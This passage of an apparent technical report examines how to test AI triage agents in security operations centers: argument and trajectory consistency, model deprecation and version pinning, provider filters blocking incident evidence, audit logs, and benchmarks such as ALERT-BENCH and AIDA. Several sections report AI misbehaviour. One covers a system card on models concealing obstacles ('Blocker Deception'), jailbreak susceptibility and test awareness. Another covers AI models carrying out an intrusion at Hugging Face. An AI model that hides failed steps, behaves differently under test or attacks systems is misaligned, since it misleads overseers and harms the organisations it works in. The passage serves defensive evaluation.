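The finding that variation in arguments is harmless doesn't apply to a SOC, and the evidence for it is weak even for office work. The correlation with success was 0.12 for arguments and 0.32 for tool sequences. The reported significance levels imply about 75 data points for each. With so few, the true correlation for arguments could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.34. The study found no effect for arguments, but it had too little data to rule out one as large as the effect for tool sequences.

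The scoring in Yagubyan's study also counted a run as a failure if an essential argument was wrong, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting. Argument consistency weights every argument equally, so harmless changes of wording can hide a rare but serious change of recipient.

A SOC needs to separate arguments by what they control:

| Argument | Example | When does variation matter? |
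|---|---|---|
| **Free text** | The note on a ticket | When the facts differ |
| **Search** | A user name, or how many hours back to look | When the searches return different evidence |
| **Setting** | How long an isolation lasts | When the value is outside the permitted range |
| **Target** | The server to isolate or the account to disable | Always |

Search arguments are the easiest to underestimate, because a search changes nothing on the network. Yagubyan gives examples of harmless variation, such as "Alice" and "alice", which find the same person when a search ignores capital letters. In log searches, small differences can change the results. If the logs record an employee as "j.smith" and the agent searches for "jsmith", it may get no results and conclude that the account did nothing else that night.

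The search period can have the same effect. Suppose an intruder tried forty accounts from a foreign address twenty hours before the 3 a.m. login. An agent that searches the previous 24 hours will find those attempts and probably escalate, while one that searches 12 hours will see only a successful login that could belong to a traveling employee. The two runs use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the search period. A tester can detect this by comparing the log entries the searches returned, and can ignore differences between search terms that find the same evidence.

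Average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether an agent chooses the right targets. If an agent isolates machines 1,000 times and chooses the wrong one five times, it is 99.5 percent accurate, but the SOC has still disconnected five wrong machines, and one of them could be the customer-order server. The test report should count wrong targets separately and describe each one.

Security agents may turn out to be more consistent than office assistants in some respects. When an alert names the machine, the agent can copy the name. Yagubyan found higher argument consistency on scheduling tasks, where the instructions gave names and times, than on vague requests. The risk of inconsistency is greatest when the alert doesn't name the target, for example when the agent has to work out from an address which of several computers was using it at the time.

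### Will better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues defend this testing against the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, just as a perfectly accurate classifier is fair because it makes no errors for any group. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, so perfect accuracy will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They add that a model can be very accurate on a benchmark and still fail when the input changes slightly.

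The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for a SOC, whose alerts don't become more difficult because researchers have written new tests. Accuracy also limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100 percent. If an agent's accuracy is a, two runs on the same alert disagree at most 2a(1 − a) of the time on average:

| Accuracy | Most that two runs can disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
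| 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

On GAIA, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but inconsistency as a share of the maximum fell only from 27 to 23 percent. The newer model is more consistent mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are almost as hard to tie to particular tasks as before. The objection is correct that better models will vary less from run to run, but the evidence gives much less reason to expect that their remaining errors will become easier to predict.

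Reducing errors may make agents consistent enough for routine alerts. If an agent with 99 percent accuracy processed a SOC's 1,000 daily alerts twice, at most about 20 decisions would change, and most of those changes would probably be harmless. But rare attacks hardly affect average accuracy. If they make up one alert in 1,000, an agent could decide all of them by coin toss and still be 99.95 percent accurate, provided it got every other alert right.

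## What happens when the model or its provider's rules change?

A consistency test covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and safety filters. If any of these parts changes, the results may no longer apply. A SOC that uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, controls only some of these parts.

### What can change

| What changes | Who changes it | Example | How the SOC finds out |
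|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | The provider, or the SOC by choice | A newer version replaces a retired one | A notice, an error, or different decisions |
| **Safety filter** | The provider | The filter blocks a malware sample that it accepted last month | A refusal, possibly during an incident |
| **System prompt** (standing instructions that the model reads before each alert) | The SOC, or the vendor that sells the agent | The vendor shortens the instructions | Release notes, if the vendor writes any |
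| **Tools** | The SOC or its suppliers | A log search returns 100 entries instead of 500 | Usually a changed decision |
| **Access** | The provider or a government | The SOC's account loses a model | Requests fail |

A change to the model can also alter the effect of existing prompts. According to *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI warns that the model writes more concisely by default and suggests revisiting prompts that ask it to "be concise". A SOC may have added that instruction to rein in an earlier, wordier model. With the new version, the unchanged instruction could produce summaries that leave out evidence.

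### Pinning a version

Providers often offer a model under both an alias, such as gpt-5-mini, and a dated snapshot name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. They can point the alias to a newer version at any time, but the snapshot stays the same. Version pinning means configuring the agent to request the snapshot, so that its model doesn't change when the provider updates the alias.

Pinning an agent to a model snapshot works only until the provider retires that snapshot. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (it still works, but has a shutdown date) or shut down. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks whether the gpt-5-mini alias will still work after its snapshot is shut down, and which model it would then point to. Switching to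 the alias might keep an agent running, but the agent would no longer be pinned to a specific snapshot.

Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model in Yagubyan's study, was available for about thirteen months. Make, an automation company, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow calling the model would fail from that date. A SOC that had chosen Sonnet 4 for its consistency scores would already have had to replace it.

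The time available to test a replacement model varies. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An older copy of the page, *Model Deprecations*, gave a general period of at least six months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows six months' notice for a group of audio models that OpenAI will remove in January 2027. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email in which OpenAI told developers it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Anthropic also warns that cloud platforms may set their own retirement dates, so a SOC that buys Claude through one of them should check that platform's dates rather than wait for an email.

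Providers also handle a model's retirement differently. Anthropic's service returns an error when software requests a retired model. On Microsoft's cloud, standard GPT-4o deployments were due to start upgrading automatically on March 9, 2026, three weeks before the model retired, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker. An automatic upgrade lets the agent keep processing alerts, but it gives the agent's permissions to a version the SOC may never have tested. For an agent that can isolate laptops, the error is safer, provided the surrounding software passes the waiting alerts to people.

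Some agents depend on more than one model. An agent that retrieves past triage cases usually relies on an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. If the embedding model changes, the agent may retrieve different cases even though the model that makes the decision is the same. The SOC therefore has to pin both models to fixed versions and track both retirement dates.

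### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a SOC tests the current and new versions of its model on 1,000 old alerts with known answers. Each version gets 50 wrong, so both are 95 percent accurate, but they have only 20 errors in common.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

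The new version corrects 30 of the old version's mistakes and makes 30 new ones. The new mistakes are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A report of accuracy alone would show no change.

A new version of the model that makes as many errors as the old one may still leave the SOC worse off, because the team had learned to work around the old mistakes. Suppose 25 of the old version's 50 errors were on alerts from one remote-access gateway, and the team had an analyst handle those alerts. Only the other 25 errors did harm. The new version makes 15 errors on the gateway's alerts and 35 elsewhere. The analyst still catches the 15, but harmful errors have risen from 25 to 35.

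A more accurate version can have negative flips too. If the new version made 40 errors and shared 20 of them with the old one, its accuracy would rise to 96 percent, but it would get 20 cases wrong that the old version got right. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cases. Analysts would need a few hours to review 20 extra escalations of traveling employees' logins, but if the new version closed three cases in which an intruder had logged in, that would be a good reason to reject it.

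Some flips are due to chance, since an agent's decisions vary between runs even when nothing has changed. If rerunning either version on the same alerts would typically turn about 12 right decisions into wrong ones, the update accounts for only about 18 of the 30 negative flips. The tester needs to run each flipped alert several times to find out which flips the update caused.

The number of flips also limits how precisely the test can measure a change in accuracy. Sixty alerts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the 95 percent margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 1.96 × √60 / 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. The new version's true accuracy could be a point higher or lower than the old version's.

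### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

OpenAI's November 2026 update improved one kind of behavior and worsened another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception".

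In a SOC with a good permission check, the omissions probably matter more than the improvement. The check already blocks many improper actions, but it doesn't catch summaries that omit a failed step. If the agent can't open the travel calendar and doesn't mention it, the analyst will assume the calendar supported the decision. To compare the old and new versions, a tester can disconnect the calendar and count how many summaries report the failure. In live use, software can compare each summary with the log of tool calls and add a warning about any call that failed.

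OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A SOC that builds its own agent on the model would have to write and test similar instructions. The tests didn't involve security alerts, so the size of the effect in triage is unknown. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own new product, so testing for it is worthwhile.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses two other changes reported in the system card. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could more easily talk them out of refusing. A SOC that switched versions may therefore find that the model refuses different requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading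 over time, and argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline. If he is right, good results on old alerts are weaker evidence of how the model will handle live ones than they used to be.

Outside reviews may not describe the released model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of the models getting into unproductive loops and ending tasks too soon, but OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. A SOC therefore has to test the exact version it will run.

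### Testing and releasing a new version

A SOC can find most negative flips before they do harm by testing a new version on old cases, running it beside the current one, and then handing over the work gradually.

The old cases form a regression set, a fixed collection that every new version must pass. It can start with the alerts from the consistency tests and add the agent's past mistakes, attempts to trigger forbidden actions, and genuine attack material that a safety filter might block. The SOC could allow no negative flips on serious cases and a small number on routine ones. If the team rewrites its instructions until the whole set passes, the results become poor evidence of how the agent will handle new alerts, so the SOC should withhold some cases from whoever writes the instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes similar regression tests that check GPT-6 Astra against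 jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

In shadow mode, the new version receives the same live alerts as the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Analysts can concentrate on the alerts where the two disagree. With 1,000 alerts a day and the error rates in the example, the versions would disagree on 60 alerts a day, and one of them would be wrong each time. The 20 shared errors would cause no disagreement, so the SOC also needs to review a random sample of the alerts on which the versions agree. Live alerts are less likely than old ones to look like a test to the model. However, shadow mode can't fully test response actions. If the new version decides to isolate a laptop, the laptop stays connected, and nobody learns how the agent would have handled what followed.

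A staged release then gives the new version a small share of the real work, such as all alerts from one office. The share should grow after a set number of reviewed alerts, not just after a week without problems. If the new version handles 50 alerts a day, a fault that affects one alert in 1,000 will appear about once every 20 days.

The security industry learned the value of staged releases from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to the program that protects its customers' computers, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often had to be repaired by hand. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind to avoid this kind of problem, but that setting covered only the program itself, not this type of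 file, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. It later introduced staged releases for such files. Pinning a model leaves a similar gap, because the provider can still change its filters.

If the new version performs badly, the SOC can roll back to the old one. It should restore the old instructions and tool settings at the same time, since the team may have adapted them to the new version. Rolling back doesn't reopen alerts that the new version wrongly closed, so the SOC also has to put those alerts back in the queue for review.

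Rollback works only while the provider still offers the old version. Suppose a SOC starts work on the day it receives 60 days' notice and spends 10 days on the regression set, 14 in shadow mode and 21 on the staged release. That leaves 15 days to roll back, and a missed intruder may take longer than that to discover. A SOC should therefore start testing a successor when the provider releases it, rather than wait for the old version's retirement notice. It doesn't need to adopt every release. OpenAI launched four models between September 3, 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) and November 17 (GPT-6.2), and few SOCs could complete this process four times in eleven weeks.

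The last step is to renew the agent's approval. A manager who allows an agent to isolate laptops without asking bases that decision on evidence about a particular setup. The approval should therefore name the model version, system prompt, tools and type of account, and it should lapse when any of them changes. If the change is only a corrected typo in the system prompt, running the regression set may be enough to renew it. A new model should go back to proposing isolations until it has met the same requirement as its predecessor.

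### When the provider's filter blocks the evidence

In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by OpenAI's models, the one described in the Australian Signals Directorate's notice. Partway through, it discovered that the models it wanted to use would not process its evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the incident from the defenders' side.

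The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gained wider control, collected credentials and moved into several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face, which uses a language model to triage its security data, discovered the break-in by connecting several of the resulting signals.

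The responders then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline of the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the filters couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

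Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The team ran it on the company's own infrastructure, so the attack data and the credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own systems before an incident.

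The company's own account doesn't include a measure of how accurate the reconstruction was. The logs were difficult to interpret. In a post for SANS, a security training organization, Rob T. Lee describes them as full of the attacking agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Because the team couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The AI analysis was evidently useful for understanding the attack, but it didn't show which machines were safe.

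The refusals look especially unfair because the attacking models had looser restrictions than the models Hugging Face first tried to use in its defense. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it when it published its account. Lee has since identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals.

### Why providers filter security work

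Providers have a strong case for these filters. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its safeguards against both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes on its own. The Hugging Face intrusion shows what can happen when a capable model runs with fewer restrictions. An attack command looks the same whether it comes from a victim's log or an attacker's notes, so a filter that checks only the text will sometimes block a defender or help an attacker. Hugging Face writes that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

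A provider can reduce the problem by finding out who is asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 7, 2026 lists two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and recommends Blue for most defensive work. For users it flags as potentially high-risk, however, OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. A SOC that submits malware every day might resemble such a user.

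Two SOCs with the same pinned model may therefore get different answers to the same request. Published results can differ from a buyer's experience for the same reason. OpenAI notes that its reported cyber results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. A SOC should apply for the access it needs before an incident, then run its regression set, including real attack logs, through that account. A refusal in this test does no harm and shows which cases need another model.

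Approved access still leaves the decision with the provider. Lee argues, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. His point seems right for urgent work, because an appeal to a provider may take longer than the attack. But to run a model in-house, the SOC needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain it, and it loses a safeguard against its own agent's mistakes. The fallback will also make different errors from the main model, so the SOC has to test it with the same regression set. Until the fallback passes, the SOC could limit it to reading logs and proposing actions.

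### When a model disappears

A SOC can also lose a model with no time to test a replacement. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For those 19 days, neither a pinned version nor a promise of 60 days' notice would have helped a SOC that depended on either model.

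The best fallback depends on what has failed. An older model from the same provider is the easiest to prepare because the SOC has probably already tested it. It would have been enough if the government had withdrawn only the newest models, but it doesn't help if the provider closes the SOC's account. A model from another provider would still be available in that case, but it may refuse to analyze the same attack evidence. A model on the SOC's own hardware avoids both problems but costs more.

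The SOC can test its choice by cutting off the main model for an hour on an ordinary weekday. During the drill, it should measure how long alerts wait before the fallback or an analyst picks them up, and whether any are lost. It should also check that the fallback hasn't inherited the main model's permission to isolate laptops, since a manager approved that permission for the main model, not the fallback.

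## Can an agent be both adaptive and auditable?

A SOC can keep a complete record of what an agent does even if the agent investigates each alert differently. Predicting what the agent will search for is harder, and establishing why it closed an alert is harder still. How much these difficulties matter depends on what the SOC would use instead of the agent and what an auditor wants to know.

### Playbooks, free agents and confined agents

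The main argument for playbooks is that anyone can read one before an alert arrives. If a playbook escalates every administrator login from a new country, an auditor knows how it will treat next year's logins as well as last year's. If a line is wrong, the SOC corrects it once for all later alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a 2025 survey, credits rule-based systems with precise, deterministic output in known scenarios. But the written playbook may not describe what the SOC does. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) cites earlier studies in which analysts often adapted their playbooks in practice.

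An agent that chooses its own searches can handle alerts that depend on something nobody wrote into a playbook. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from recordings of staged attacks. An alert reported a new scheduled task (a program that Windows starts automatically) whose name and folder matched genuine Windows tasks. A rule based only on the alert's text would classify the task as harmless. But a search showed that a person's account had created it, whereas machine accounts had created the other 17 tasks recorded in Windows folders. Another search showed that the person had logged in over the network from a different computer. A SOC could now add both searches to its playbook, but an agent that chooses its own searches might run them before anyone has seen the trick.

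A compromise is to let agents work only within fixed workflows. In *CORTEX*, one agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as the one for logins from two places too far apart for the time between them. Other agents run the set checks in each workflow, and the system escalates the alert if any workflow results in escalation. The paper compares this system with a single agent that had the same tools. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.66 for the single agent. F1 combines the share of escalations that were justified with the share of real problems that were escalated, and a perfect score is 1. However, CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent. It also used more than five times as many tokens, so the workflows may not explain the whole improvement. Four of the paper's seven authors work for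 Fluency Security, a security company.

Barbieri and colleagues restrict the agent's actions instead of its investigation. Their agent can search the logs freely, up to a set number of searches. It must then submit a report with set fields, and separate software carries out the requested action only if the report is complete and the action is on a list of permitted actions. In 18 simulated attacks, the agents blocked the intruder 13 times, 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. Once, the agent reported that it had not confirmed an attack. In the other four trials, the software rejected the agent's output because it lacked a proper report. One of these agents had written eight well-formed reports earlier but left the report out of its final message.

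In all five failed trials, the intruder went on to infect seven machines and take four files. A SOC that uses this design should therefore send rejected reports to an analyst immediately. The trials included no harmless activity, so they don't show how often the agents would block legitimate traffic.

### Reconstructing what happened

An auditor who wants to know what the agent searched for, what it found and what it did needs good records, but doesn't need the agent to be predictable. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that writes every step to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry names the component that produced it and can point to the event that triggered it. A reader can therefore trace a conclusion back to the model call and the evidence behind it.

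How the records are organized matters as much as how complete they are. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which tests agents that develop trading strategies, gave a language model the records of 44 runs and asked it to find specific evidence. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, the model found all of it, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unsorted and unlinked, the model found 43 percent of the evidence, and the researchers could replay none of the decisions.

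Missing entries are harder to notice than disorganized ones. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recorded 48 runs of simple accounting tasks, then deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from copies of the records. The altered records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each had lost the same calls. Checking that all the required tools appeared caught only half of the altered records, because the other half came from tasks that required no tools. Comparing the altered records with a separate record made by the software that ran the tools caught every deletion. A SOC could similarly compare its agent's log with the SIEM's record of the searches it received.

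In an earlier study, *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian explains that his software filled in a default when it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer. For suspicious payments, the default was "investigate". The logs can mislead because they don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. A SOC should keep the model's original answer as well as the decision its software extracted.

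### Replaying a decision

An auditor may also ask to see the decision reproduced. Software can replay the model's saved responses or run the model again, but the results mean different things.

In Nakajima's system, a replay repeats the software's own steps but makes no new model calls. When a request matches a recorded one, the system supplies the saved response. A SOC could use this to show that the permission check and the hourly cap worked as logged, but not that the model would make the same decision again, and Nakajima doesn't claim otherwise. A buyer who sees a vendor replay 100 old alerts with identical results should ask whether the model ran during the replay.

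Rerunning a model tests the consistency of only its current version. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that doesn't guarantee exact replay of calls to a hosted model, on the grounds that rerunning a prompt a month later is a new experiment. A SOC that runs its own model with deterministic inference can get closer to exact replay. Otherwise, the best available measure is how often reruns agree, such as the same closure in 19 of 20 reruns on the frozen evidence.

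### Explaining a decision

Neither a full log nor a successful replay establishes why the agent made its decision. With a playbook, the reason is the line that matched the alert. An agent can also write a reason, but the model generates that text the same way as the rest of its output, and the text may leave out what affected the decision.

Written reasons can also mislead whoever checks them. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a checking model had to decide whether a banking assistant could grant a referral offer that had expired. The checker wrongly approved the offer in 18 of 20 requests when its input included the assistant's written reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may have contributed to the difference. This was also a single case that Khatchadourian had selected, and a different checker refused all 40 requests.

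Changing the evidence is a better way to find out what influenced a decision. Suppose the agent closes the 3 a.m. login alert and writes that the employee was traveling. The tester can delete the trip from a frozen copy of the calendar, then run the agent several times with the trip and several times without it. If the agent closes the alert just as often without the trip, the trip probably had little influence on the decision. Nakajima's software reduces the computation these tests require, because it can branch a saved run at any step and rerun only the steps after the change. But each test covers one piece of evidence on one alert, so a SOC can't explain every closure this way.

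### Does a repeatable agent make better decisions?

An earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents* seemed to show that a SOC that expects audits would be mistaken to choose a model solely because it repeats its decisions most reliably. Khatchadourian ran seven models 4,705 times on invented cases of suspicious payments, trades that might break a portfolio's limits, and errors in financial data. He found no detectable correlation between determinism and accuracy (r = −0.11). Small models repeated their decisions 94 to 100 percent of the time but were right only 20 to 42 percent.

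The correlation is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. It came from 21 combinations of model and task, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.49 to 0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The revised paper leaves it out. It also drops the portfolio cases, which had inconsistent totals and labels, and analyzes 2,957 runs of the other two tasks.

The revision also removes the stress-test results, which covered restarting the model, corrupted data and a market shock. Khatchadourian had measured only the normal condition, on ten cases. The stress figures were all projections, so they are not evidence of how any agent behaves when something goes wrong.

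The warning about repeatable agents doesn't depend on the correlation. In the revised data, Granite 3.3, a small model used as a text-only baseline, made the same recorded decision in all eight runs of every payment case without ever looking anything up.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) does find a link between consistency and accuracy, based on 8,000 runs of four models. When a model's runs of a task followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82 to 87 percent of the time. When they followed four or more, it was right 41 to 65 percent of the time. Part of this gap arises because hard tasks cause both variation and mistakes. Among easy tasks, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

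These findings are compatible because Khatchadourian compared different models, while the later figures compare tasks given to the same model. Like Yagubyan's results, the later figures give a SOC some reason to distrust its agent on alerts it investigates differently each time, but they don't show that the most repeatable model is the most accurate.

### What varies when the decision doesn't

In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested two newer models on 100 payment and data cases, running each case three times. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case. The lowest possible score is 33 percent, when all three runs differ.

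| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| **Tools, in order** | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| **Tools, arguments and results** | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full trajectories differed in about two-thirds of cases. Some of these differences were only in wording. But in one case, Sonnet searched past corrections with one term on the first run and a slightly different term on the other two. The first search found nothing, while the others found a record of 50 similar cases that had been escalated. The model escalated every time, but an auditor would find different evidence for the decision depending on the run.

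Khatchadourian also tested two small models on a task where every case required the same four lookups. Apart from one case with formatting errors, all eight runs of each case matched exactly in their decisions, final text and trajectories. This suggests that a fixed workflow can make the whole record repeatable. But the models and the task were also different, so the workflow may not be the only reason for the match.

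The payment task resembles triage, since the agent looks up a few records and then dismisses, investigates or escalates an alert. In a SOC, where agents have even more to search, decisions would probably also be more stable than trajectories. The percentages may differ, because the cases were invented, the tools always returned the same result for the same request, and nobody was trying to deceive the agent. No independent expert had judged whether the decisions were right.

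### Five ways to investigate 1,247 alerts

The most direct evidence on free investigation in a SOC comes from ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built from recorded logs. They gave five methods the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Every method used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the same search tools.

| Method | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
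| **Direct-Prompt** | Makes up to three searches and decides | 40.4% |
| **Self-Refine** | Investigates, then reviews its own decision | about 51% |
| **ReAct** | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | about 52% |
| **Self-Consistency** | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| **Chain-of-Verification** | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 70.2% |

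(The two approximate figures follow from totals and F1 scores in the paper.)

The simplest method performed best, but no method was close to good enough to close alerts on its own. Using more computation didn't improve results. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts when it found no records at all, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. The empty results may not have caused all of the extra closures, because alerts that are hard to search for may also be hard to judge. But a search can also return nothing because the agent used the wrong name or time period, and none of the five methods checked for that. In all, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations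 that found no records.

This habit is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations without any records also led to 937 correct closures of harmless alerts. A SOC that reviewed a random sample of all the closures made without records would find about four in five correct, and might not notice that nearly every attack in that group had been closed too.

Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the decisions Self-Refine changed, the agent had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

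Majority voting failed for a different reason. If an agent escalates an attack with probability p on each independent run, a majority of three runs escalates it with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises an escalation probability of 80 percent to about 90 percent, but lowers one of 40 percent to about 35 percent. It makes the agent do what it usually does more consistently, which doesn't help on attacks the agent usually misses. The comparison with a single ReAct run isn't exact, because the voting runs used a higher temperature.

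The methods missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 escaped all five. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 88 percent of the attacks, but it would have required running all five methods and sent 27 percent of all alerts to analysts. Most of the attacks were therefore detectable with these tools, and how each agent investigated determined which ones it found.

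### How AIDA reduced missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides an investigation among four components:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a decision.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and it records a failed search differently from an empty one.
- The Adversary looks for errors in the proposal. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
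- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for more evidence.

All of them work from an append-only ledger of evidence, proposals, objections and decisions. The Judge applies a stricter rule to closing an alert than to escalating it. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, but to close one it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closure.

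In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven logins by one employee within three minutes. The Adversary objected that no login had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless. The ledger records this exchange, so an auditor can see the mistaken proposal as well as the final decision.

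AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent. It sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0 percent that a perfect system would have escalated because they were attacks. The other methods sent 8.5 to 14.0 percent. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while Direct-Prompt cost less than 2 cents.

The challenge procedure doesn't seem to have reduced the misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close, so the Strategist's proposals also missed only seven attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. It raised five false alarms instead of one,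 a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement may come from the Strategist's instructions. The team told it to treat a missed attack as far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and not to assume an alert is harmless because a search finds nothing. They also told it that for scanning alerts, the requested web address or the name of the visiting program may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suited the test unusually well, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of web servers. The team had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for running services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights.

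The five methods were compared on one recording of a simulated attack. Only AIDA was also tested on a second recording, which contained different kinds of attack. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among the 337 alerts in that recording and raised two false alarms. Both recordings come from the same family of datasets, so performance in a real SOC could be quite different.

The study also provides little evidence about consistency, because each method was run only once on each alert. Self-Consistency's run included three investigations of every alert, but the paper reports only the majority decision. The closest thing to a repeated test is a comparison of AIDA on different models. AIDA made the same number of each kind of error on the 300 alerts with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but the two versions disagreed on two alerts. With Llama 3.1 8B, AIDA failed almost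 completely, with an F1 score of 0.098. A SOC that adopts AIDA would therefore still need to run its own repeated tests.

### What to examine and when to stop

HESP moves much of the investigation out of the language model and into ordinary software called the controller. Liu and Wang built HESP for organizations that can't send their logs to an outside provider and have to use small models on their own hardware. The controller keeps a list of possible causes, with a probability for each, and a table of how often each search returns each result under each cause. After every search, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying each cause's probability by the chance of that result under that cause and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

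The controller chooses the search with the largest expected reduction in entropy per unit of cost. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible cause. It measures the controller's uncertainty and is higher when many causes are about equally likely.

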